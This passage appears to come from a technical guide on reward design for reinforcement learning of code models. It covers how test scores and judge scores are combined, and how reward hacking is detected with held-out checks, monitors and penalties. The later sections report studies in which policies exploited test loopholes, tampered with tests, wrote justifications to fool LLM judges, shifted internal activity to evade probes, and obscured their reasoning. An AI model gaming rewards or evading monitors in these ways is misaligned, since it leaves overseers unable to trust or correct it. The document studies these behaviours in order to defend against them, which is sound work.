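| Constraint on average coverage | 0.2 + 0.2λ | 0.6 − 0.3λ | B until λ passes 0.8 |
| Pareto comparison | – | – | Neither |

### Why a weight of 0.8 can mean very little

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so a score affects training only to the extent that it varies within the group. Suppose a policy's test suites all have coverage between 0.96 and 1.00, the judge's scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the reward gives coverage a weight of 0.8 and the judge's score a weight of 0.2. Coverage can then change the reward by at most 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, while the judge's score can change it by up to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

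A 0.16 lead in the judge's score offsets the full range of coverage scores. If both scores are spread evenly and independently over their ranges, the judge's score decides the ranking in about 83% of the pairs where the two disagree. Coverage would need about 94% of the weight to have equal influence. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't correct this imbalance, because it happens after the scores are added.

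*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, gives the same warning about scores with high variance. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that if two scores tend to move in opposite directions, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages.

### Normalising each score separately

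One remedy is to put every score on the same scale before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by that score's own standard deviation. It then applies the weights, adds the results, and rescales the total across the whole training batch.

The GDPO paper's simplest example has two attempts, each scored on two pass/fail rewards. If one attempt does better on one reward and they tie on the second, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71. GRPO gives the same advantages if one attempt does better on both rewards, while GDPO gives ±1.41 before normalizing across the batch.

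Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Three attempts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives them all zero advantage. The paper says that GDPO's advantages would be non-zero, but with equal weights they are also zero, because the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. GDPO can separate two attempts with the same total when other attempts in the group have different totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, makes this more general point about continuous rewards.

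After separate normalisation, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean roughly what they say. That can be a mixed blessing, as four suites show:

| Coverage | Judge | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.840 | −1.48 | +0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.880 | −0.34 | +0.37 |
| 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.920 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.928 | +1.03 | −1.12 |

The last column omits the batch step. The suite the judge rates highest misses one branch in 25. It ranks first under the ordinary weighted sum but last, by a wide margin, under separate normalisation. If the missing branch is trivial, ranking the suite last is the worse result.

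Normalization stretches a score that varies only slightly until it varies as much as the others. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on a small constant in the denominator to limit this. Such constants are normally tiny and would have little effect at the spread of 0.017 here. It would be safer to ignore coverage in any group where it varies by less than a chosen threshold.

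*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting aims still interfere when they update the same policy. Which weights work well may also change during training. In a tool-use experiment in *SAW* (2026) with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing.

Liu and colleagues tried GDPO on code with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 24,000 problems. One reward was the share of test cases passed, and the other went to short responses that passed every test. On four benchmarks, the average share of test cases passed was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. The researchers then added a reward for programs that ran without an error. With all three rewards, the two methods' pass rates were within 0.7 points of each other, but GDPO's programs crashed or failed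 to compile slightly less often.

Under GDPO, adding the third reward cut the share of programs with such errors on one benchmark, CodeContests, from 13.2% to 2.5%, but lowered the pass rate on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points. A program that ran without them could earn this reward even if it printed the wrong answer. None of the rewards was a quality judgement, so the experiment doesn't show how well separate normalisation works when a judge makes errors.

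### Making the judgement conditional

In their January 2026 survey, Masud and colleagues advise designers to base the reward on execution wherever they can run the code, and to make preference scores conditional on the result. They warn against weighted sums that let a proxy make up for failed execution. As an alternative, they cite Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model's reasoning only when the resulting code works.

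The survey found that fixed weighted sums were common in the work it covered, but few papers explicitly reported normalising scores first. It also recommends that researchers report how sensitive their results are to the weights. The survey included no experiments of its own, so this advice is based on patterns in other researchers' work.

Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence, from mathematics. They rewarded a model for correct answers and for keeping its responses under 4,000 tokens. Short responses were much easier to learn, and reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results on AIME, a set of competition problems:

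| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the unconditional reward, the model's responses became shorter and less accurate. Adding the gate recovered some accuracy under GRPO. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy above the starting point but also led to more long responses.

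For code, a gate is useful even when the tests have most of the weight. If the test score is either 0 or 1 and has more than half of the weight, no failing program can outrank a passing one. But when every attempt at a task fails, the test scores are all zero, so the advantages depend only on the judge's scores, and the policy learns to write wrong programs that the judge rates highly. Giving the judge a small weight doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. With a gate, every attempt gets zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

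On hard tasks, where the policy might otherwise learn nothing, a designer might open the gate to programs that pass only some of the tests. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for the share of tests passed with rewards for passing all of them, using GRPO and a related method. Rewarding the share gave the policy something to learn from on more problems, but it didn't reliably produce a better model. They explain that partial solutions can push the policy in directions that cancel out, and that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. For instance, a fee function that always returns 5 passes two of suite D's three tests but contains none of the company's rules for surcharges or discounts.

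### When the tests are wrong

A strict gate gives zero reward to any program that fails a test, so a correct program that fails one faulty test gets zero however highly the judge rates it. Paul and colleagues note that methods for generating tests often produce brittle or mistaken ones, and OpenAI's audits found faulty tests in benchmarks too.

How much harm the veto does depends on how good the policy is. Take the earlier example of a test suite that accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's programs are correct, the share of rejected programs that are really correct is

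0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 9.5%

If 90% of the policy's programs are correct, the share of apparent failures caused by errors in the tests rises to 49%. The tests haven't changed, but the stronger policy makes fewer real mistakes. A gate that works well early in training can therefore become much less fair later.

Replacing the gate with a weighted sum has limited benefit. The judge can lift a failed program above a passing one only if the tests have less than half of the weight. But then the judge can also overrule correct tests, and a policy that learns to exploit the judge can earn high rewards for wrong programs that the tests caught. When the tests and the judge strongly disagree about a program, the designer can instead leave that attempt out of the update until someone has checked the test. This loses some training data, and it works only if the judge is accurate enough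 that its disagreements are worth checking.

### Training on tests and a judge

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent on real software issues using a learned judge, a reward model that reads the agent's whole attempt and answers yes or no to whether it solved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Training with this score instead of rewards from tests raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems the agent solved by three percentage points, or about 15 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

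The reward model isn't independent of the tests, though. Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by whether each attempt had passed the task's tests, so it learned to predict test results, along with any mistakes in them. It does give more detailed scores than the tests. If eight attempts all fail, the tests score them the same, but the reward model can still give the highest score to the one that looks most likely to pass. It wasn't trained to judge whether the code was readable or well designed.

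An early comparison in the same work shows how much training can depend on the choice of judge. Two reward models were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The agent trained with one improved smoothly, but training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

The first reward model was consistently better at telling successful attempts from failures, and its scores were about three times as well *calibrated*. When a well-calibrated model gives a group of attempts a score of 0.9, about 90% of them are successful. Calibration matters especially when a designer adds the judge's score to a test result of 0 or 1, because an overconfident judge's score has too much influence on the reward.

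Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, combine a judge with execution in a different way. They train a 4-billion-parameter model to write "skills", which are short instructions that a separate coding agent can reuse. The reward for a skill is

reward = λ × quality + alignment × improvement

Here λ is a fixed weight. Quality is a judge's rubric score for the skill. Improvement is the agent's result on a task with the skill minus its average result without it. Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the agent followed the skill. If the agent normally solves a task a quarter of the time and solves it with the skill, the improvement is 0.75. If the judge finds that the agent mostly ignored the skill and sets alignment at 0.2, the improvement counts as only 0.15.

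This reverses the survey's arrangement, because the judge's assessment determines how much the measured result counts. That makes sense here, since the agent might have succeeded without the skill's help. The quality score doesn't depend on whether the skill helped, so a well-written skill still receives some reward even if no agent uses it.

The trained model raised the agent's average pass rate on software tasks from 29.3% to 40.4%, compared with 34.5% when the model had learned only from examples. The main ablation removes kinds of skill and stages of managing them, not parts of the reward, so it can't show how much combining measurements and judgements contributed.

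### Ockhamareto's reward for a whole suite

Masud and colleagues found no Pareto-based rewards in the work they surveyed, which ran to the end of 2025. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced one with Ockhamareto, which trains a model to write a complete test suite in a single reply. All of its scores are measurements. It starts with

quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference implementation + 0.8 × mutation score

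A suite that doesn't run gets zero. Coverage has no weight, and Huang and colleagues say that rewarding it would encourage assertions like suite A's.

The number of tests enters through a Pareto comparison. Within each group, one suite dominates another if its quality is at least as high, it has no more tests, and it is strictly better on one of the two. A suite that no other suite dominates gets a bonus of 0.15, plus up to another 0.15 for being among the smallest of these. The reward then goes through the simplified form of GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. With each call in its own test, and the four mutants used earlier, the fee suites would score as follows:

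| Suite | Tests | Quality | Dominated? | Bonus | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | By B and C | 0 | 0.20 | −0.61 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | No | 0.30 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| C | 2 | 0.80 | By B | 0 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| D | 3 | 1.00 | No | 0.15 | 1.15 | +0.34 |

C loses the bonus because B kills as many mutants with one fewer test. This is the useful part of the gate, since it discourages redundant tests without penalizing every test.

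Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a suite that gives up quality to be smaller can still earn a bonus. D is better than B but can't dominate it because D has more tests, so B remains undominated and gets twice D's bonus. This contradicts another claim in the paper, that any such suite is dominated by a larger, better one and earns nothing. Huang and colleagues later write, consistent with the formula, that if one suite has one more test and catches one more mutant than another, neither dominates.

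The bonus therefore brings back the fixed trade-off between size and quality that the Pareto comparison was supposed to avoid. The smallest undominated suite gets 0.15 more than the largest, as much as about 19 extra points of mutation score would add. D still scores higher than B only because its quality is 0.20 higher. If there were ten mutants and D killed just one more than B, that difference would be 0.08 and B would score higher.

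The experiments show the same trade-off. When Huang and colleagues doubled both parts of the bonus, the average suite shrank from 2.60 tests to 2.31, and the mutation score fell from 49.9% to 47.2%. As written, the formula would give the full bonus to an empty suite, because no suite could have fewer tests. The training code presumably excludes that case.

### Credit for each test

A single advantage for the whole suite would still treat its best and worst tests alike. Ockhamareto therefore adds an adjustment for each test, based on the share of mutants that test was the first to kill.

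In the paper's example, a suite has three passing tests. The first kills 40 of 100 mutants, the second kills 2 more, and the third kills no new ones, so their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.14 gives +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14, and multiplying by a weight of 0.5 gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. Every token in a test gets that test's result added to the suite's advantage. A test that fails on the reference implementation gets a penalty instead of a score based on its kills.

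The same calculation penalizes a useful test in suite D. The suite's three tests are the first to kill 75%, 0% and 25% of the mutants, so their adjustments are about +0.21, −0.17 and −0.04. The boundary test, at 25%, catches a fault that the others miss, but it loses credit because its share is below the suite's average. Its total stays positive because the suite's advantage is +0.34, but in a weaker suite the total might be negative.

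Credit also depends on the order of the tests, as with other marginal rewards. Huang and colleagues intend this, because developers often run the first few tests most frequently. They also say that the adjustments leave the suite's overall advantage unchanged. The adjustments do sum to zero across the tests, but generally not across the tokens, because a longer test's adjustment applies to more tokens.

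In practice, the method could match tests to their tokens in only 67.8% of attempts. The rest trained with a single advantage.

### What Ockhamareto improved

Huang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with Ockhamareto and with their own version of *MIST-RL*'s method, which rewards each test for the new mutants it kills. They scored the first five tests in each suite. ULT is a set of Python library functions, and TestGenEval-Lite comes from large open-source projects. The faults in CodeContests are people's wrong answers, not mutants.

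| Benchmark | Training | Tests | Faults caught | Branch coverage | Tests that pass on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | None | 2.53 | 14.5% | 20.5% | 27.6% |
| | MIST-RL | 4.67 | 31.3% | 45.9% | 72.7% |
| | Ockhamareto | 2.60 | 49.9% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| HumanEval+ | None | 4.70 | 69.1% | 44.2% | 86.2% |
| | MIST-RL | 4.94 | 74.5% | 49.7% | 96.7% |
| | Ockhamareto | 3.10 | 81.6% | 51.3% | 94.5% |
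| MBPP+ | None | 4.68 | 58.5% | 20.2% | 78.6% |
| | MIST-RL | 4.89 | 64.0% | 22.6% | 93.1% |
| | Ockhamareto | 3.12 | 67.8% | 23.9% | 93.7% |
| CodeContests | None | 3.21 | 11.6% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| | MIST-RL | 4.90 | 32.4% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| | Ockhamareto | 3.04 | 44.6% | 64.7% | 61.5% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | None | 5.00 | 16.6% | 29.1% | 46.7% |
| | MIST-RL | 5.00 | 18.4% | 22.3% | 85.0% |
| | Ockhamareto | 3.33 | 23.1% | 34.8% | 57.6% |

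Ockhamareto caught the most faults on every benchmark and used fewer tests than *MIST-RL*. On ULT, its first test caught 33.3% of the mutants, more than *MIST-RL*'s first five tests combined.

Branch coverage rose on all five benchmarks, although the reward didn't include it. A test can't kill a mutant in code it never runs, so a reward for kills also encourages the policy to reach more of the program. Some of the rise on ULT and CodeContests probably came from suites that had previously failed to run.

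The comparison with *MIST-RL* isn't quite even. Huang and colleagues describe that method as training a model to write one test at a time with feedback, but they asked every model for a whole suite at once. The other trained models also wrote 12 to 16 tests on average, and the scoring ignored everything after the fifth. Ockhamareto credits the first test that kills each mutant, so its policy learns to put the strongest tests early, where this scoring counts them. But its lead doesn't depend entirely on that cut-off. In a separate study of 100 functions that compared suites at many sizes, *MIST-RL* stayed about 20 points behind the best available suites, while Ockhamareto was within three to five.

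Both additions to the reward seem to help. The mutation score on ULT fell from 49.9% to 41.2% without credit for individual tests, to 40.0% without the bonus for small suites, and to 18.9% without either. Surprisingly, rewarding shorter suites helped catch many more faults, perhaps partly because longer suites have more chances to include an incorrect test. The share of tests that passed on the reference was also much lower without either addition, at 42.0%.

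Correctness is the weak point. The share of tests that passed on the reference was lower than *MIST-RL*'s on four of the five benchmarks, by 27 points on TestGenEval-Lite. This is consistent with the reward's weights, since one wrong test in a suite of three lowers quality by about 0.07, and killing another 8% of the mutants offsets that.

Stronger credit for individual tests was also associated with lower correctness. As the weight of this credit rose from 0 to 0.75, the share of passing tests on ULT fell steadily from 77.1% to 62.5%. Larger models also had lower pass rates after training. The 27-billion-parameter version caught more mutants than the smallest (61.0% compared with 49.9%), but a smaller share of its tests passed (60.1% compared with 68.8%).

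Incorrect tests are less serious when an engineer has a trusted implementation, because the engineer can run the suite against it and delete the tests that fail. Without one, there is no automatic way to tell which tests are wrong. If another model's programs then had to pass every test to earn reward, correct code would fail.

Ockhamareto does not score whether a suite is readable or matches a written requirement. A designer could add a judge's score as a third dimension of the Pareto comparison, but fewer suites would then be dominated. If quality, size and the judge's score were unrelated and had no ties, an average of 2.7 suites in a group of eight would be undominated on quality and size, and 4.5 on all three scores. More than half of the group would then receive the bonus, including any suite that led only on the judge's score.

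## Finding and correcting a faulty reward during training

Any of these rewards can fail partway through a run, once the policy learns to exploit a flaw that the designer missed. The reward keeps rising when this happens, so the designer needs a separate measurement, never used in the reward, to notice the problem.

### Comparing the reward with an independent check

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which both the training reward and actual success can be measured exactly. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It submits a solution file and a test file, and earns reward if the test passes. The researchers also check whether the expression solves the original problem, but never use the result in training. An attempt that passes the test without solving the problem counts as an exploit. For some policies, the pass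 rate climbed while the share of problems they solved collapsed.

Real tasks rarely have an exact answer like this, so designers use the best substitute they have. For a policy that writes programs, they can run held-out tests. For one that earns reward for coverage, they can measure the mutation score. For either, people can review a random sample. Here is an invented example for a policy that writes tests for the delivery fee:

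| Training step | Branch coverage (the reward) | Mutation score (the check) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 85% | 61% |
| 100 | 96% | 64% |
| 150 | 99% | 52% |

The warning sign is that coverage rises while the mutation score falls after step 100. The 20-point gap at the start isn't a warning, because the two percentages measure different things. Small changes can be due to chance, though. If the check is a pass rate of about 50% on 200 new tasks each time, two readings can differ by 10 points when nothing has changed. Using the same tasks every time removes some of this noise.

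A check also has to be able to detect what the reward misses. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) bases reward on a deliberately leaky evaluator and uses a strict one only for auditing. Held-out tests from the same source as the training tests might be no stricter. If neither set includes a heavy parcel for a non-member, both will pass a program that gets that fee wrong.

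Earlier runs are a poor guide to when reward hacking will start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the *onset* of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits. The researchers recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Policies that exploited the reward more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more, the average error was 24%. Checks therefore need to continue throughout training and should raise an alert long before half of the attempts are exploits.

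### Stopping, repairing and discarding

When the reward and the check diverge, someone should read attempts that score well on the reward and badly on the check. The held-out test may be faulty. If instead the policy is exploiting the reward, the designer can stop training, restore a version saved before the divergence, and repair the reward.

If the policy exploits the faulty reward on every attempt, the repaired reward scores every attempt zero, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Restarting from an earlier version of the policy avoids this because that version still makes some attempts that don't exploit the reward, and training can reinforce them.

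Designers also need to discard the exploits, especially if they plan to reuse successful attempts as training examples. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed their tests. About 1.2% of these were exploits that the tests had missed. Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to exploit the reward during reinforcement learning. After training on them, every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so except Llama 3.1 8B, and two of them exploited it in 80–90% of attempts at their peak.

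The filter therefore has to use something other than the faulty reward. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) applies a separate detector to answers that pass, then trains on the ones that remain. In its experiments, a model trained without a loophole solved 48.4% of a set of mathematics problems, while a model trained with a loophole and no filter solved 5.7%.

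Fixing every loophole by hand may not be practical. Deng and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them. This is a reason to check each attempt for exploits automatically.

### How well can a detector recognise an exploit?

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect exploits. They gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and treated a program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one as a possible exploit. They also checked for edits to the test files and asked language models to judge the final programs.

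People then reviewed the submissions that these methods had flagged. For the 308 submissions by Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, the published counts give these results:

| Check | Exploits caught, out of 11 | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 3 |
| Held-out tests | 6 | 6 |
| Edits to test files | 0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the number of exploits as 12, but its counts for each judge and each agent add up to 11.)

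Half of the solutions that the held-out tests flagged were not exploits. Three were honest mistakes, such as a slow algorithm, and three were rough shortcuts that the researchers classed as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Of the five exploits that these tests missed, three had failed the visible tests as well, so they would have earned no reward for passing, and the other two passed all the tests.

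Neither agent edited the test files. A third agent, Gemini CLI, changed the test script once before its final run, although its program was correct anyway. It also deleted the script five times after passing. A file check catches tampering with little effort, but it can't detect a program that contains memorised answers or show whether an edit earned any reward.

The judge looks much better, but only four of the 11 exploits were on problems with clear instructions and valid tests. GPT-5 caught all four, but with a sample this small, it could still miss about half of such exploits in general. The researchers also assumed that nearly all unflagged submissions were honest, so an exploit that got past every check wouldn't appear in these figures.

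Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Gabor and colleagues quote figures from METR's study of GPT-5 on more complex tasks, where 2.3% of attempts were exploits and the monitor missed 16.7% of those exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts. At those rates, about 30% of flagged attempts would be exploits. A person can identify the false alarms during an audit, but an automatic penalty would fall mostly on honest attempts.

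### The Qwen Team's behaviour monitor

A judge that receives only the final program can't determine how the policy produced it. For example, a correct patch looks the same whether the policy worked it out or found the original fix online. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that examines the whole attempt, logging the policy's commands, network access, version-control operations, file reads and edits, and final patch.

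The monitor compares this log with a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies what evidence to look for, what information might have leaked, and how to respond. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor penalizes individual tokens to reduce the reward for the shortcut.

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and turned off network access where the task didn't need it. It then reviewed attempts on its training tasks and found seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Attempts that retrieved material containing the solution made up 4.3% of the total and passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that looked up a fix elsewhere also passed slightly more often than average. Attempts showing the other five behaviours, such as tampering with tests, passed less often, but those shortcuts may still have helped, since the policy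 may have used them mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve.

After each stage of training, the team samples new attempts, prioritizing those that passed or triggered the monitor. An agent searches them for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list before training resumes.

The team compared policies trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the averages, with the last two rows calculated from the published figures:

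| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Share of unflagged attempts that passed | 65% | 61% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, as we would expect if some of the earlier passes had depended on shortcuts. Unflagged passes rose because there were many more unflagged attempts, not because a higher share of them succeeded. The policy may have learned to solve more tasks without shortcuts, or to use shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. We can't tell which from these figures, because they rely on the same monitor to classify attempts as unflagged.

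An independent human review of randomly chosen unflagged passes could show how common exploits are among them. If reviewers checked 59 passes and found no exploits, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 passes, again with no exploits found. At ten minutes per pass, the two samples would take about 10 and 50 hours, which is practical at a few points in a training run. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every exploit they see, so they need the full log as well as the patch.

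### Penalising an attempt or leaving it out

When a monitor flags an attempt, the designer can reduce its reward or exclude it from the update. The choice changes what GRPO teaches the policy. Suppose a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing. Eight attempts include one correct solution, four honest failures and three exploits, and the monitor catches two of the exploits. If an excluded attempt is also left out of the group's mean and standard deviation, the advantages are:

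| Attempt | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Each honest failure | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Each caught exploit | −0.58 | −1.41 | No update |
| Missed exploit | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |

The missed exploit always gets as much credit as the correct solution. A penalty of 3 only gives a caught exploit the same credit as an honest failure. A penalty of 6 gives it less, but creates a large difference in credit between caught and missed exploits. The policy can respond by solving the task or by hiding the exploit better. Excluding caught exploits puts less pressure on the policy to hide them, but doesn't directly discourage them. If the monitor excludes most of a batch, the few exploits it misses make up a larger share of what remains.

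In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both responses on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with the same rewards of 0.5 and 3, and left a loophole that let a program replace the tests meant to judge it. They didn't prompt the policy to use the loophole or show it examples. They trained ten times with each setting. They counted a run as exploiting the reward if exploits outnumbered correct solutions or the policy almost stopped producing correct ones, and every unmonitored run met that definition.

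They tried two kinds of real monitor, an LLM judge and a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. They also simulated monitors by taking perfect labels and flipping some at random:

| Monitor | Penalising flagged attempts | Excluding flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Most runs still exploited the reward, and the policies changed their internal activity to evade the probe | The internal activity didn't change, but exploits that the probe couldn't recognise still spread |
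| LLM judge | Most runs still exploited the reward | No improvement over a penalty |
| Simulated, 70% or 90% accurate | Worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy | – |

The simulated monitors did well because their errors, unlike a real monitor's, had no pattern for the policy to learn.

The size of the penalty also matters. If the monitor is 90% accurate and the penalty is 3, an exploit receives an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt that solves the task with probability *s* receives an average of 0.5 + 3*s*, minus 0.3 for false alarms, which is higher than the exploit's reward only when *s* is above 20%. At the 35% success rate that Wong and colleagues use, an honest attempt receives an average of 1.25.

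This makes hard tasks particularly risky, and GRPO adds to the risk by giving an exploit a larger advantage when few other attempts pass. With an easier set of problems, the policy's initial solve rate was 49% rather than 20%, and six in ten unmonitored runs exploited the reward rather than all ten. Training on easy problems before hard ones may not help, however, since Deng and colleagues found that it made reward hacking worse.

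Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *HACKTRACE* that weak penalties fail. Their reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight multiplied by a monitor's score from 0 to 1. The monitor, like a probe, reads the policy's internal activity. Without it, 82–91% of passing attempts were exploits. Weights of 2 or 10 reduced this to 1–5%, but a weight of 1 left about 30%, and a weight of 0.5 had almost no effect. At 0.5, an exploit with the maximum monitor score still receives a reward of 0.5, which is more than the 0 for an honest failure.

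The stronger penalties also raised honest passes from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. Many of these programs were still wrong, since only 16–17% of all attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests. The prompts had told the policy to pass the tests by any means, which probably made exploits unusually common at the start and may have made them easier to recognise.

Stronger penalties can also harm training. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing almost only incorrect programs. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tries a compromise that keeps flagged attempts in the update but reduces their advantages, mostly for exploits that earned a high reward.

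### A monitor in the reward is another proxy

Once a monitor's score affects the reward, a model can increase its reward by changing that score without changing its behaviour. According to Wong and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that penalising a model when a monitor finds signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

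The same problem later appeared with monitors that don't read the reasoning. In Wong and colleagues' runs, policies penalised by an LLM judge began to justify their exploits. Explanations followed the code in 29% of exploits, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly less likely to recognise exploits with these features, but the correlations were very weak, so no single trick explains why it failed.

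Policies penalised by a probe first used exploits that the probe had never recognised. After these exploits had become common, the policies' internal activity also shifted so that the probe gave the same kind of text a lower score. A designer who looked only at the final policy would see both effects at once and might not realise that the probe's original blind spots had let the exploits spread.

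Jiang and colleagues saw a detector fail even more completely. It scored attempts by the words they contained, and the researchers used its score as a penalty with a weight of 10. By step 240, its AUC, the probability that it scores a random exploit above a random honest attempt, had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The detector was now much worse than guessing and usually scored honest attempts higher than exploits. Exploits made up 46% of the passing attempts in training.

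This doesn't happen to every monitor. A penalty based on a broader set of features of the code and tests still worked after 240 training steps, when exploits made up 1.2% of passes. But 240 steps is a short test, and a longer run or a more capable policy might expose a weakness.

### Keeping the check separate or renewing it

One response is to keep some monitors out of the reward and use them only for checking. In the run where the word-based detector failed, Jiang and colleagues also had such a monitor on the policy's internal activity, and it still flagged 96% of the exploits. The policy had learned to change its wording, which had little effect on this monitor.

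A monitor kept out of the reward can still fail if it shares the weaknesses of the judge used in the reward. Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on attempts by policies trained against one LLM judge. The first judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the others' by 30–34%, although the others had not affected training. Held-out tests, a log of the policy's actions and human review are safer checks on an LLM judge because they depend on different evidence.

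A separate check takes computing time or people's time on every sample. It doesn't correct the policy, so exploits continue to earn reward until someone acts on the result. The check also becomes less independent each time the designer uses it to make a choice. If someone tries 20 versions of a reward and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that version may score well because of weaknesses in those tests. Reserving a set of tests until the end avoids this but leaves fewer tests for monitoring the run.

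The alternative is to update the monitor as the policy changes, as the Qwen Team does. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves. Its experiment supports using a monitor, but it compares training with and without one, so it doesn't show how much the regular updates contributed.

Wong and colleagues tested an updated monitor by training a new probe on exploits from three unmonitored runs, then repeating those runs with the probe as a penalty. The policies neither exploited the reward nor learned to evade the probe. With the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed exploits, but the policies' internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the original probe. This suggests that even a monitor trained on the right exploits can start to lose accuracy before reward hacking returns.

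Updating the monitor involves more than retraining it. The team has to collect new exploits, confirm that they are exploits, and check that the new rules don't flag honest work. They also have to rescore saved attempts after each update, since a fall in flagged attempts means little if the definition of an exploit has changed. The team can add a pattern only after the policy has begun to use it, so some exploits will earn reward before the monitor can recognise them.
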